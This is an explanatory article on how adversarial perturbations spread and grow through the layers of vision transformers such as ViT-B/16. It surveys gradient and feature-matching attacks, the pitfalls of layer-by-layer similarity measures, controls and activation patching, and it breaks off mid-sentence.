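# How adversarial perturbations grow through the layers of vision transformers

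## What are vision transformers and adversarial perturbations?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of identically built layers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that alters the network's output, though the image often looks the same to a person. Vision transformers are vulnerable to such changes, like the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition before them. Researchers can compare the network's intermediate results for the clean and attacked images after any of its dozen or more layers.

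### One image through ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed the original transformer, which was designed for machine translation, as little as they could. ViT-B/16, their "Base" size with patches of 16×16 pixels, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

A vision transformer can divide a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, each holding 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch's numbers into a vector, the patch token, which also has 768 entries. The model then puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens and adds a learned position embedding to every vector to mark its position. The result, $z_0$, is a table of 197 tokens with 768 entries each.

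The class token starts from a value learned in training, which is the same for every image. An attacked photograph and its clean original therefore have the same class token before the first layer, and any later difference between their class tokens must come from the patch tokens.

With the layers numbered $\ell = 0, \dots, 11$, each one performs two updates:

$$z'_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_\ell))$$

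$$z_{\ell+1} = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean of the token's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step at which information passes between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and all the tokens' keys gives a set of weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. ViT-B/16 does this in parallel with 12 sets of learned matrices, called heads, and combines their results. The MLP is a two-layer network that widens each token separately to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768.

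Both equations add the module's output to the token. This running sum is the residual stream, and after layer 11 it consists of $z_0$ plus 24 updates. A final layer normalisation and a linear classifier then compute the class scores from the class token alone. A disturbance in a patch token therefore affects the label only if attention carries it into the class token at some layer, and layer 11's updates to the patch tokens cannot affect the label.

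### Budgets

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply swap it for another, so a definition of an adversarial perturbation needs a limit on size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual one. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier labels correctly, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, if $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, and if the classifier's highest score goes to a wrong class. The number $\epsilon$ is the budget. Two ways of measuring $\delta$ are common:

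$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the whole change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows every value to move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if they all move by eight levels, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 12.2. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker can spread the change over many values or concentrate it in a few. A budget of 3 allows a shift of about two levels in every value, or a shift across the full range in nine values.

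Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a few levels can be enough because small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. This grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. Each output of a ViT's patch embedding is such a sum, with $n = 768$. A change with random signs mostly cancels out, and where the weights are of similar size it typically moves the sum by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{768}$, some 28 times less. However, one pattern of pixel changes cannot in general line up with the weights of all 768 outputs, so this argument alone does not show that the attacked patch tokens are very different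 from the clean ones.

### Attacks on the label

Goodfellow and colleagues derived from this reasoning the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. One such step changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with $\epsilon$ equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, rather than to find the smallest change that works.

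Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images from two small-image datasets. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar loss, and the team conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

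PGD can fail, though. Croce and Hein examined a network whose scores were so large that the gradient of the loss came out as zero for almost every pixel. This left PGD with no gradient to follow, so the network looked robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no decisions, restored the gradient and exposed much of the weakness. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses, a gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed accuracy under AutoAttack for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness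 Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

This also affects measurements inside the network. When an attack fails because it has no usable gradient, the late layers' activations will differ little between the clean and the attacked image, and it is easy to misread that small difference as evidence that the network is stable.

### Attacks on the representation

An attack on the label succeeds as soon as a wrong class has the highest score, and where the internal vectors end up is of no concern. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, set a different aim. They chose a source image $I_s$, an unrelated guide image $I_g$ and a layer $k$, and looked for a picture that stays close to the source in its pixels while its representation $\phi_k$ at that layer comes as close as possible to the guide's:

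$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

This feature-matching attack uses no class labels, so it also works on a network without a classifier. When there is a classifier, the attack still causes it to give wrong labels. Sabour and colleagues attacked CaffeNet, a convolutional network, on 100 random pairs of images with $\delta$ at 10/255. CaffeNet never gave the attacked image the label of its source, and in 95% of cases it gave the label of the guide. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) applies the same kind of search to transformers, where every image that shares the representation of a lizard picture will be treated as a lizard.

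The CaffeNet experiments also include an early layer-by-layer measurement. For each layer, Sabour and colleagues took the units that were active for the source image, the attacked image or both, and calculated the share that was active for both.

| CaffeNet layer | Shared after a label attack | Shared after feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| C1, first convolution | 94% | 78% |
| C3 | 85% | 60% |
| C5 | 70% | 33% |
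| FC7, last layer before the class scores | 39% | 12% |

The overlap shrinks with depth under both attacks, and it is smaller under feature matching at every layer. Perturbation size may explain some of that gap, since the label attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce the wrong label, while feature matching could use its whole budget. A second result is harder to attribute to size. When the team optimised a perturbation against a linear approximation of the network around the source image, the perturbation closed no more than about a fifth of the distance to the guide. Against the real network, it closed at least half the distance at most of the layers they tried. So the accumulation of many small aligned changes, which explains FGSM well, does not obviously explain feature matching.

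### The idea of amplification

The claim that networks amplify perturbations goes back to work on a defence. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried to clean attacked images before they reached Inception v3, another convolutional network. They first trained a denoiser to restore the pixels of the clean image. On attacks with a budget of 16/255 against models that included Inception v3, the denoiser removed most of the noise, cutting the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy slipped from 14.4% to 13.8%.

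To find out why, they compared the representations of clean and denoised images at successive layers of Inception v3, measuring the difference relative to the size of the clean representation. The noise left by the denoiser grew from layer to layer, which they called the error amplification effect. At the top layer, the difference was nearly as large as the one produced by the untreated attack and far larger than the one produced by Gaussian noise. The results are averages over only 30 images and one attack, but the comparison with Gaussian noise suggests that the growth is not just a general sensitivity of deep layers.

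Liao and colleagues trained their second denoiser to make the network's class scores for the denoised image match those for the clean one, without comparing the images' pixels. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, with a loss of half a point on clean images. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked images. A large change to the pixels can evidently do less harm than a small one, depending on how the later layers process it. The defence is weaker than its accuracy suggests, because the attacks were built against the classifier without its denoiser. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could have optimised against both.

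### Vision transformers under attack

When vision transformers arrived, it was an open question whether they would behave differently. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked ViTs and ResNets (a standard family of convolutional networks) on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, an eighth of 8/255, and accuracy fell for every model. Which family was more robust depended on the training data and the attack. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the ViTs did better than ResNets of similar size, most clearly against PGD. With pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger, the ResNets did better against FGSM and the ViTs did better against PGD. These rankings don't settle which family is more robust, because eight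 steps of plain PGD are a weak test compared with AutoAttack.

Perturbations computed for ViTs followed the borders of the patches, unlike those computed for ResNets. They also hardly transferred between the two architectures. A perturbation made for ViT-B/16 lowered the accuracy of a comparable ResNet by 2.5 points, and one made for the ResNet lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by only 0.4 points. An attack on a ViT thus exploits something particular to how ViTs process images, so results from CaffeNet or Inception v3 cannot be assumed to hold for ViTs.

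Bhojanapalli and colleagues also removed layers one at a time and found that ViTs still worked without almost any single layer. They report that the patch tokens change little in the later layers, which mainly gather information in the class token. They did not follow an attacked image through those layers, but later researchers did this for ViT-B/16 and found that its difference from the clean image stays small through the early layers and becomes large towards the end. This growth is not obvious from the two update equations, since all twelve layers have the same form and width, and each only adds to what it receives. The question is how a change that is tiny at the input, and still small several layers later, ends up determining the output.

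## How is the effect of a perturbation measured layer by layer?

Researchers follow a perturbation through a vision transformer by running the same network on the clean image and the perturbed one, storing the token vectors after every layer, and comparing the two runs. For ViT-B/16, each run produces 13 tables of token vectors, counting the input to layer 0, with 151,296 numbers in each. A measure reduces each pair of matching tables to one or a few numbers. Plotting these numbers against the layer gives the divergence profile.

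Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, applied this procedure to a ViT-B/16. They created 500 pairs by taking five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and using a feature-matching attack to move each one towards the class token of a randomly chosen target image. Their profiles show small differences in the early layers and large ones in the last three. The conclusions such a profile can support depend on which vectors go into it, how the measure behaves and what the researchers compare the profile with.

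### Which vectors to compare

A difference in the class token after layer 11 can directly affect the predicted label, but the class token is less informative early in the network. After layer 0, it still contains the starting value that all images share, which is part of why even two unrelated photographs can have similar class tokens in the early layers.

The patch tokens give 196 comparisons per layer. Averaging them can hide a local change. If an attack makes ten tokens orthogonal to their clean versions and leaves the other 186 unchanged, the average cosine similarity is 0.949. Islam and colleagues avoid this by plotting the share of tokens in each range of similarity. Patch tokens have the opposite weakness to the class token, because a difference that appears in them at the very end of the network cannot affect the label.

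The result also depends on where in a layer the measurement is taken. Islam and colleagues measure at three points: the output of the attention module, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the addition. Suppose the stream entering a module has length 10, and the module adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. Suppose an attack leaves the incoming stream unchanged but replaces the update with another of length 1, at right angles to both the stream and the original update. The cosine between the clean and attacked module outputs is then 0, but the cosine between the resulting streams is 100/101, or about 0.990. In their data, the residual stream looks more stable than the module outputs, but this may simply be because each update is small compared with the stream it is added to.

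### Cosine similarity and relative change

Let $z_\ell$ be a clean vector at layer $\ell$ and $\tilde z_\ell$ its perturbed counterpart. The two most common measures are

$$\cos(z_\ell, \tilde z_\ell) = \frac{z_\ell \cdot \tilde z_\ell}{\|z_\ell\|\,\|\tilde z_\ell\|} \qquad\qquad r_\ell = \frac{\|\tilde z_\ell - z_\ell\|}{\|z_\ell\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. If a perturbation doubles a vector's length without turning it, the cosine stays at 1 while the relative change $r_\ell$ is 100%. Ignoring length is partly justified because every module applies layer normalisation to its input, which cancels a common scale factor. But the residual stream keeps the extra length, so a later update of a given size turns the longer vector less.

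A more serious problem is the shape of the cosine curve. If the change is orthogonal to the clean vector, then

$$\cos(z_\ell, \tilde z_\ell) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r_\ell^2}}$$

Let the relative change double at each of four steps:

| Relative change | Cosine | Fall in cosine since the previous step | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | | 2.9° |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 5.7° |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.014 | 11.3° |
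| 0.4 | 0.928 | 0.052 | 21.8° |
| 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.148 | 38.7° |

Even when a perturbation grows by the same factor at every layer, a plot of the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations looks flat at first and then drops sharply. For small changes, the cosine is about $1 - r_\ell^2/2$, where $r_\ell$ is the relative change at layer $\ell$, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the cosine's distance from 1. A sharp late drop is therefore not evidence that late layers amplify the perturbation more than early ones. Plotting the angle or the relative change on a logarithmic scale avoids this distortion.

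The word "similar" is also too vague without a number, because two vectors with a high cosine similarity can still differ substantially. If the cosine between the original and perturbed vectors is a positive number $c$, the relative change is at least $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. At a cosine of 0.995, the vector has moved by at least 10% of its length. The highest range in the patch-token plots by Islam and colleagues runs from 0.8 to 1.0, and a token at the lower edge has moved by at least 60%.

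Relative change is easier to read, but its denominator can vary from layer to layer. If the difference between the two runs grows from 1 to 2 while the clean vector grows from 10 to 40, the absolute difference doubles but the relative change halves, from 10% to 5%. Anyone claiming that a perturbation grows therefore needs to specify which measure they are using. Neither measure accounts for direction, and two changes of 10% can affect the label very differently if the later layers respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other.

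### Growth across a single layer

The growth ratio compares the difference after a layer with the difference before it:

$$g_\ell = \frac{\|\tilde z_{\ell+1} - z_{\ell+1}\|}{\|\tilde z_\ell - z_\ell\|}$$

If the clean vectors in the doubling example all have the same length, the growth ratio is 2 at every step. The product of the ratios over all layers is the total growth. For the class token alone, the ratio at layer 0 is undefined, because the difference before that layer is zero.

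Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a variant to detect adversarial images. They divide the squared difference by the number of dimensions $D_k$ and take the ratio between consecutive stages of the network:

$$d_k = \frac{\|\tilde z_k - z_k\|^2}{D_k} \qquad\qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + 10^{-4}}$$

The small constant keeps the ratio from becoming very large when there is almost no difference to begin with. Dividing by $D_k$ matters in convolutional networks because their stages have different sizes. In a ViT, all layers have the same size, so the division cancels out. The difference is still squared, so doubling it gives a ratio of about 4.

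Squaring the ratios also affects how concentrated the growth seems. Yun and colleagues measure concentration as the largest ratio's share of the sum of all ratios. Suppose that over five layers the difference grows by factors of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 8. The last layer accounts for 50% of the sum of the plain ratios, but 80% once they are squared. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, it accounts for 43% of the total growth. Whether one layer seems to do most of the amplifying can therefore depend a good deal on the formula. Yun and colleagues measured growth in ResNets and VGGs, which are both convolutional networks, so their values cannot be used as estimates for a ViT.

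A growth ratio measures only how much a layer stretches the difference produced by one particular attack, and the layer might stretch some other difference far more. Yun and colleagues therefore treat the observed growth as a lower bound on the layer's local Lipschitz constant, the largest stretching factor near the given input.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Cosine and relative change both add up contributions from all 768 coordinates of a token, and a few very large coordinates can determine the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this for language models by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

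$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

One study examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in versions with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, the same dimensions as ViT-B/16. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

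For vectors with these proportions, the cosine and the relative change can make a disturbance look modest even when the attack has replaced every value except the large coordinate. For example, if that coordinate is 180 in both the clean and the attacked vector, and the other 767 values are unrelated but have a combined length of only about 21 in each, the cosine is still 0.986 and the relative change is 17%.

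A large coordinate that varies a lot causes the reverse error, because if the attack shifts it, the cosine can fall steeply while the other 767 values hardly move. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from a late layer of BERT, the cosines over the remaining coordinates explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. They also set individual coordinates to zero and found that the ones that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way.

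Vision transformers also have very large coordinates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them on the class token of a small ViT, which is a problem because researchers here are most interested in that token's vector. In vision encoders, *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) finds outlier tokens that stay similar across different images, largely because they share large values in the same coordinates. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that in transformers generally, a few coordinates reach thousands of times the median, stay almost constant after the first few layers and act like a fixed bias. Setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. A coordinate can evidently be essential to the network and still carry no information about how two images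 differ, so it makes sense to leave it in the model but remove its constant part from the comparison.

As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel propose standardising each coordinate at each layer by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a study of attacks, both statistics should come from a separate set of clean images so that the attack cannot affect them. However, standardisation gives the same weight to coordinates that barely vary as to those that carry most of the signal. A layer-by-layer profile is more convincing if it has the same shape with and without standardisation.

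Subtracting a mean can greatly change cosine similarity. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compares the patch tokens of a single image with one another. After layer 11 of ViT-B/16, their average cosine was 0.686, but it fell to 0.005 when the image's mean token was subtracted. The high raw value therefore came from a component that all the tokens shared. The near-zero value is less informative, because 196 vectors of equal length that add up to zero must have an average cosine of −1/195. These figures compare tokens within one image, so they do not show how much a shared component inflates the similarity between clean and attacked images.

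### Whole sets, classes and features

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations of many images at once. Put the clean vectors of $n$ images at one layer into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the perturbed ones into the rows of $Y$, and subtract the mean from every column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 when the images have the same arrangement relative to one another in both sets, even if one set is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. This is useful for comparing two different networks, whose coordinates do not correspond. For two runs of one network the coordinates do correspond, and ignoring a rotation becomes a drawback. If an attack adds the same vector to the representation of every image, subtracting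 the column means removes it and CKA stays at exactly 1, while the classifier may get every label wrong. CKA also gives no value for a single image.

The effect can also be measured in terms of classes. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, applied the final classifier of ViT-B/16 to the class token after each layer, as if the network ended there. This gives the probability of the correct class at each layer and the first layer at which that class ranks highest. Despite the paper's title, the images were blurred or noisy rather than altered by an optimised attack. Models fine-tuned on such images ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer, on average, than the original model did, and the difference was clearer for blur than for noise. Each model's average includes only the images for which it ranked the correct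 class first at some layer, so the averages cover different sets of images.

The final classifier was trained on the output of layer 11, so it may misinterpret an earlier layer that holds the same information in another form. An alternative is to train a separate linear classifier, called a linear probe, for each layer. Krishna Kumar used such probes to predict the class from the class token of ViT-B/16, with an accuracy of 2.3% after layer 0, 38.3% after layer 6 and 84.2% after layer 11. Since even a probe trained on layer 0 recovers little class information, an attack may leave the early class probabilities unchanged because there was little information to change. The disturbance may still be present in a form that becomes relevant later.

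Gao and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each token from a few of them. Theirs had 24,576 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in a token, and read the output of the penultimate layer. They measured the cosine between the feature activations of a patch in the clean image and the same patch in the corrupted one. Fine-tuning on heavily blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the distribution of these cosines stayed nearly the same. The measure may have missed the improvement because it compared patches, whereas the classifier reads the class token. For adversarial attacks, another difficulty is that the autoencoder learns its dictionary from ordinary images, and the comparison leaves out whatever it fails to rebuild. Part of an adversarial change could be left out this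 way, so the size of the rebuilding error should also be reported.

Neuron importance takes some account of what the rest of the network does with an activation. Islam and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient and add up the products over the patches:

$$I_j^\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,j}^\ell \, g_{i,j}^\ell$$

Here $a_{i,j}^\ell$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for patch $i$, and $g_{i,j}^\ell$ is the gradient of a chosen output with respect to it. Their product estimates how much that output would fall if the activation were set to zero. The estimate is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. In the sum, positive and negative contributions from different patches can cancel.

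They then select the most important neurons for the clean and the attacked image, with a cut-off that ranges from the top 0.1% to the top 2%, and call a neuron adversarial if it appears only on the attacked image's list. This cut-off ignores how much a neuron's importance changes. A neuron that moves from just below the threshold to just above it counts, while one that doubles in importance but was already on the list does not. The lists can also be very short, since the top 0.1% of a module with 768 outputs is less than one neuron. Any change to an image will reshuffle the ranking somewhat, so the share of adversarial neurons means little without the same figure for a harmless change.

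### Controls

With any of the measures above, a profile for attacked images shows how the clean and attacked runs diverge across layers. To attribute the profile's shape to the attack, researchers need to compare it with profiles from the same network and measure for random noise of equal norm, harmless changes to the image, pairs of unrelated images, and attacks with other objectives.

Random noise serves as a baseline because it shows how much the network amplifies a change that nobody has optimised. Liao and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise in this way for Inception v3. The noise should match the adversarial perturbation in both the L2 and L∞ norms, or a difference in their effects may only reflect a difference in size. If the attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, one can match both norms exactly by keeping the size of each change and choosing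 its sign at random, except where this would push a value outside the valid range.

Noise alone is too narrow a baseline. Yun and colleagues calibrated a detection score, based partly on growth ratios, to wrongly flag 5% of harmless images. When they calibrated it only on noisy images, it flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. When they calibrated it on cropped, mirrored and noisy images together, it flagged between 4% and 6% of each. These figures are averages over ResNets and VGGs, but the problem should also arise in ViTs, where behaviour that is unusual compared with noise may be ordinary for a cropped photograph. Mirroring and cropping also complicate patch-by-patch comparisons in a ViT. Mirroring moves the content of the leftmost patch to the rightmost, so the positions have to be matched first. Cropping shifts the content relative to the patch grid, so an exact match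 between patches may not exist.

The cosine similarity between unrelated images marks the lower end of the scale at each layer. If unrelated images score 0.6 at a layer, a score of 0.6 between a clean image and its attacked version would mean that the attack had erased everything specific to the image, whereas much of the original would remain if unrelated images scored only 0.1. Islam and colleagues plot this comparison for the class token, using each clean image and its target.

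The choice of attack can produce part of the profile. The attack that Islam and colleagues used optimises the class token at the end of the network, and it can stop once that token has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target's. A large difference in the last layer is therefore the intended result, and the open question is how it arose. Attacks on the label don't require the final vector to match a target. Yun and colleagues tested several, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the margin between class scores. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) targets each transformer block in turn, looking for the perturbation that minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked representations at that block. If the largest divergence moved with the targeted layer, the profile would reflect the choice of target at least as much as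 a weak point in the network. Failed attacks can make a network look stable, so successful and failed attempts should be reported separately.

### From difference to cause

Even a well-controlled profile gives only correlational evidence, because the differences it shows between the two runs at some layers may not influence the label. Activation patching tests this influence directly. It runs the network on a target input, replaces some of the activations at layer $\ell$ with those stored from a source input, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the source's output, the patched activations causally affect the result.

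Activations can be patched in either direction between the run on the clean image and the run on the attacked one. Copying clean activations into the attacked run tests whether they are enough to restore the original label, and copying attacked activations into the clean run tests whether they are enough to change it. The replacement must be partial, for example one token or the output of one module, because replacing the whole residual stream at any depth gives the later layers exactly what they received in the source run, so they must produce the same output.

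*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies causal tracing, a form of patching, to vision transformers for medical images. It adds Gaussian noise to the patch tokens, which lowers the probability of the correct label, and then restores the MLP activation of a single layer to its clean value. That layer's indirect effect is how much of the lost probability returns. The method repeats this for every layer, with 32 noisy runs per image, and selects the three layers with the largest effect for editing. An adversarial perturbation could replace the noise without any other change to the method.

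In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) examine how far a representation's influence on the output can diverge from the information it contains. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, which has the same 12 layers as ViT-B/16 but larger patches, to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then paired images, such as one with two objects and the same image with the second object removed. At each layer, they moved tokens between the model's runs on the two images and recorded the difference between the scores for "two" and "one". They also trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

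| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Early | Hardly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Middle | Only roughly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Last | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, around 90% | No |
| Class token | Last | Yes | Yes |

In the early layers, patching in the missing object raised the answer from one to two. In the middle layers, moving the first object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer to two, even though that object is present in both images. The token evidently contained some information about the rest of the image, but not the total. In a test with three objects, patching in one such token raised the answer from one to two at layers 7 and 8, but never to three.

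Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token, so later updates override anything patched into the class token there. They call this account preliminary. The evidence comes from one model, a toy task and 20 image pairs. The images in each pair differ by a whole object, whereas an attacked image differs from its original by a faint pattern.

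Under attack, late patch tokens could likewise easily differ greatly from those in the clean run without affecting the label, while a middle-layer difference that barely lowers the cosine decides it. Patching also has limitations. If the disturbance reaches the class token by two routes and either one is enough to change the label, repairing only one will not restore the label, so that route will seem not to matter. A patched run also combines activations that the network would never produce together, and its later layers may respond to the mismatch itself. A related test injects a disturbance of fixed relative size at a chosen layer and measures the resulting change at the output, which gives the downstream gain of that layer without requiring an attacked image.

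## How different are clean and attacked images at each layer?

Islam and colleagues report that in ViT-B/16, the class tokens of clean and attacked images are nearly the same in layers 0–2, gradually diverge in layers 3–8, and are very different in layers 9–11. They take this as evidence that adversarial effects spread and grow from layer to layer. They also built a defence, NeuroShield-ViT, that acts on early layers.

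The attack optimises the final class token, so it produces a large difference at the last layer by design. It is more useful to look at how the difference develops in earlier layers and whether the attacked images were close to the originals.

### The attack behind the measurements

The feature-matching attack comes from *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. Like the search by Sabour and colleagues, it reduces the squared distance between two representations, here the final class tokens of the attacked image $x_0 + \Delta x$ and the target image $x_t$. If $f$ gives that token for an image and the loss is half the squared distance, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

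$$J^\top \big(f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_t)\big)$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, which holds the rate at which each entry of the representation changes with each pixel value. For ViT-B/16, it has 768 rows and 150,528 columns. Each step of the attack moves the pixels against this gradient, so it makes the largest changes to the pixels that most reduce the remaining gap.

The loss has no term for the intermediate layers, so the attack does not directly control what happens there. The loss also does not penalize the size of $\Delta x$. The attacked image stays close to the original only because a small change is enough and the search then stops. On ImageBind's vision encoder, which has 630 million parameters, the search needed about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.09 and about 25,000 at 0.001.

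### The class token

The set-up largely fixes both ends of the class token's curve. Before layer 0 the cosine is exactly 1, because all images share the same starting value. At the other end, the search can stop when the attacked token reaches a cosine of 0.97 with the target's token, an angle of about 14°. If the clean and target tokens have a cosine of 0.2, an angle of 78°, then the angle between the clean and attacked tokens must lie between 64° and 93°, which is a cosine between 0.43 and −0.04. Any network on which the attack succeeds will end up in this range, whichever layers amplify the perturbation.

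The curve between the two ends is easier to interpret as a fraction of the gap between the clean and target tokens at the same layer. Imagine that the clean and attacked tokens have a cosine of 0.97 after layer 5. If the clean and target tokens have a cosine of 0.70 there, the attacked image has covered only a tenth of the gap:

$$\frac{1 - 0.97}{1 - 0.70} = 0.1$$

If the clean and target tokens also have a cosine of 0.97 there, the ratio is 1, and the attacked image is already as far from its original as an unrelated photograph is. Islam and colleagues plot the clean–target curve needed to calculate this ratio. The ratio across layers would be better evidence of amplification than the raw cosine.

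The three bands also don't show which layers amplify the difference most, because cosine similarity falls mainly in the later layers even when every layer multiplies the difference by the same factor.

### The patch tokens

Unlike the class token, the patch tokens carry image content from the start. Islam and colleagues found that in layers 0–2, between 80% and 100% of patch tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 with their clean counterparts. This held for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. In later layers this share falls, but less in the residual stream than in the attention and MLP outputs.

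This is better evidence for small early differences than the class token provides. It rules out the possibility that the attack replaces the content of most patches at the very start and the network then carries the replacement through. But it does not show that the early layers are unaffected. Where 80% of the patch tokens are above a cosine of 0.8, about 39 of the 196 are below it, and each of these has moved by at least 60% of its length. A few strongly altered patches could matter a great deal if later attention layers draw on them, and the distribution does not show whether the same patches are affected from one layer to the next.

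The residual stream, as a running sum, can look more stable simply because each update is small beside it, and this remains true over many updates. Suppose the stream has length $R$ and is the same in both runs, and the network then adds $n$ updates of length $u$. Suppose also that the attack replaces every one of these updates with an unrelated one, and that all the vectors are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the clean and attacked module outputs is then 0 every time, but the cosine between the two streams is

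$$\frac{R^2}{R^2 + n u^2}$$

With $R = 10$ and $u = 1$, the six updates of the last three layers lower the stream's cosine only to 0.94. All 24 updates would lower it to 0.81, still in the highest range of the plots. A stream can therefore look stable in these plots even if the attack has replaced everything the modules wrote into it.

The same formula shows that a few late updates can produce the large change in the class token only if they are large compared with the stream or if the differences they introduce point in similar directions. In the example, each replaced update introduces a difference of length 1.4. Six such differences add up to a length of 3.5 if they are at right angles to one another, but to 8.5 if they all point the same way. Some alignment is likely, because the differences have to move the class token towards the attack's target. Measuring how much would require comparing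 the directions of the differences from layer to layer, which cosine similarities between the two runs do not reveal.

### The share of adversarial neurons

Islam and colleagues also asked whether the network relies on different neurons for the attacked image. Let $T_{\text{clean}}$ and $T_{\text{adv}}$ be a module's lists of the top $p$ per cent of neurons by importance for the two images. The share of adversarial neurons is then

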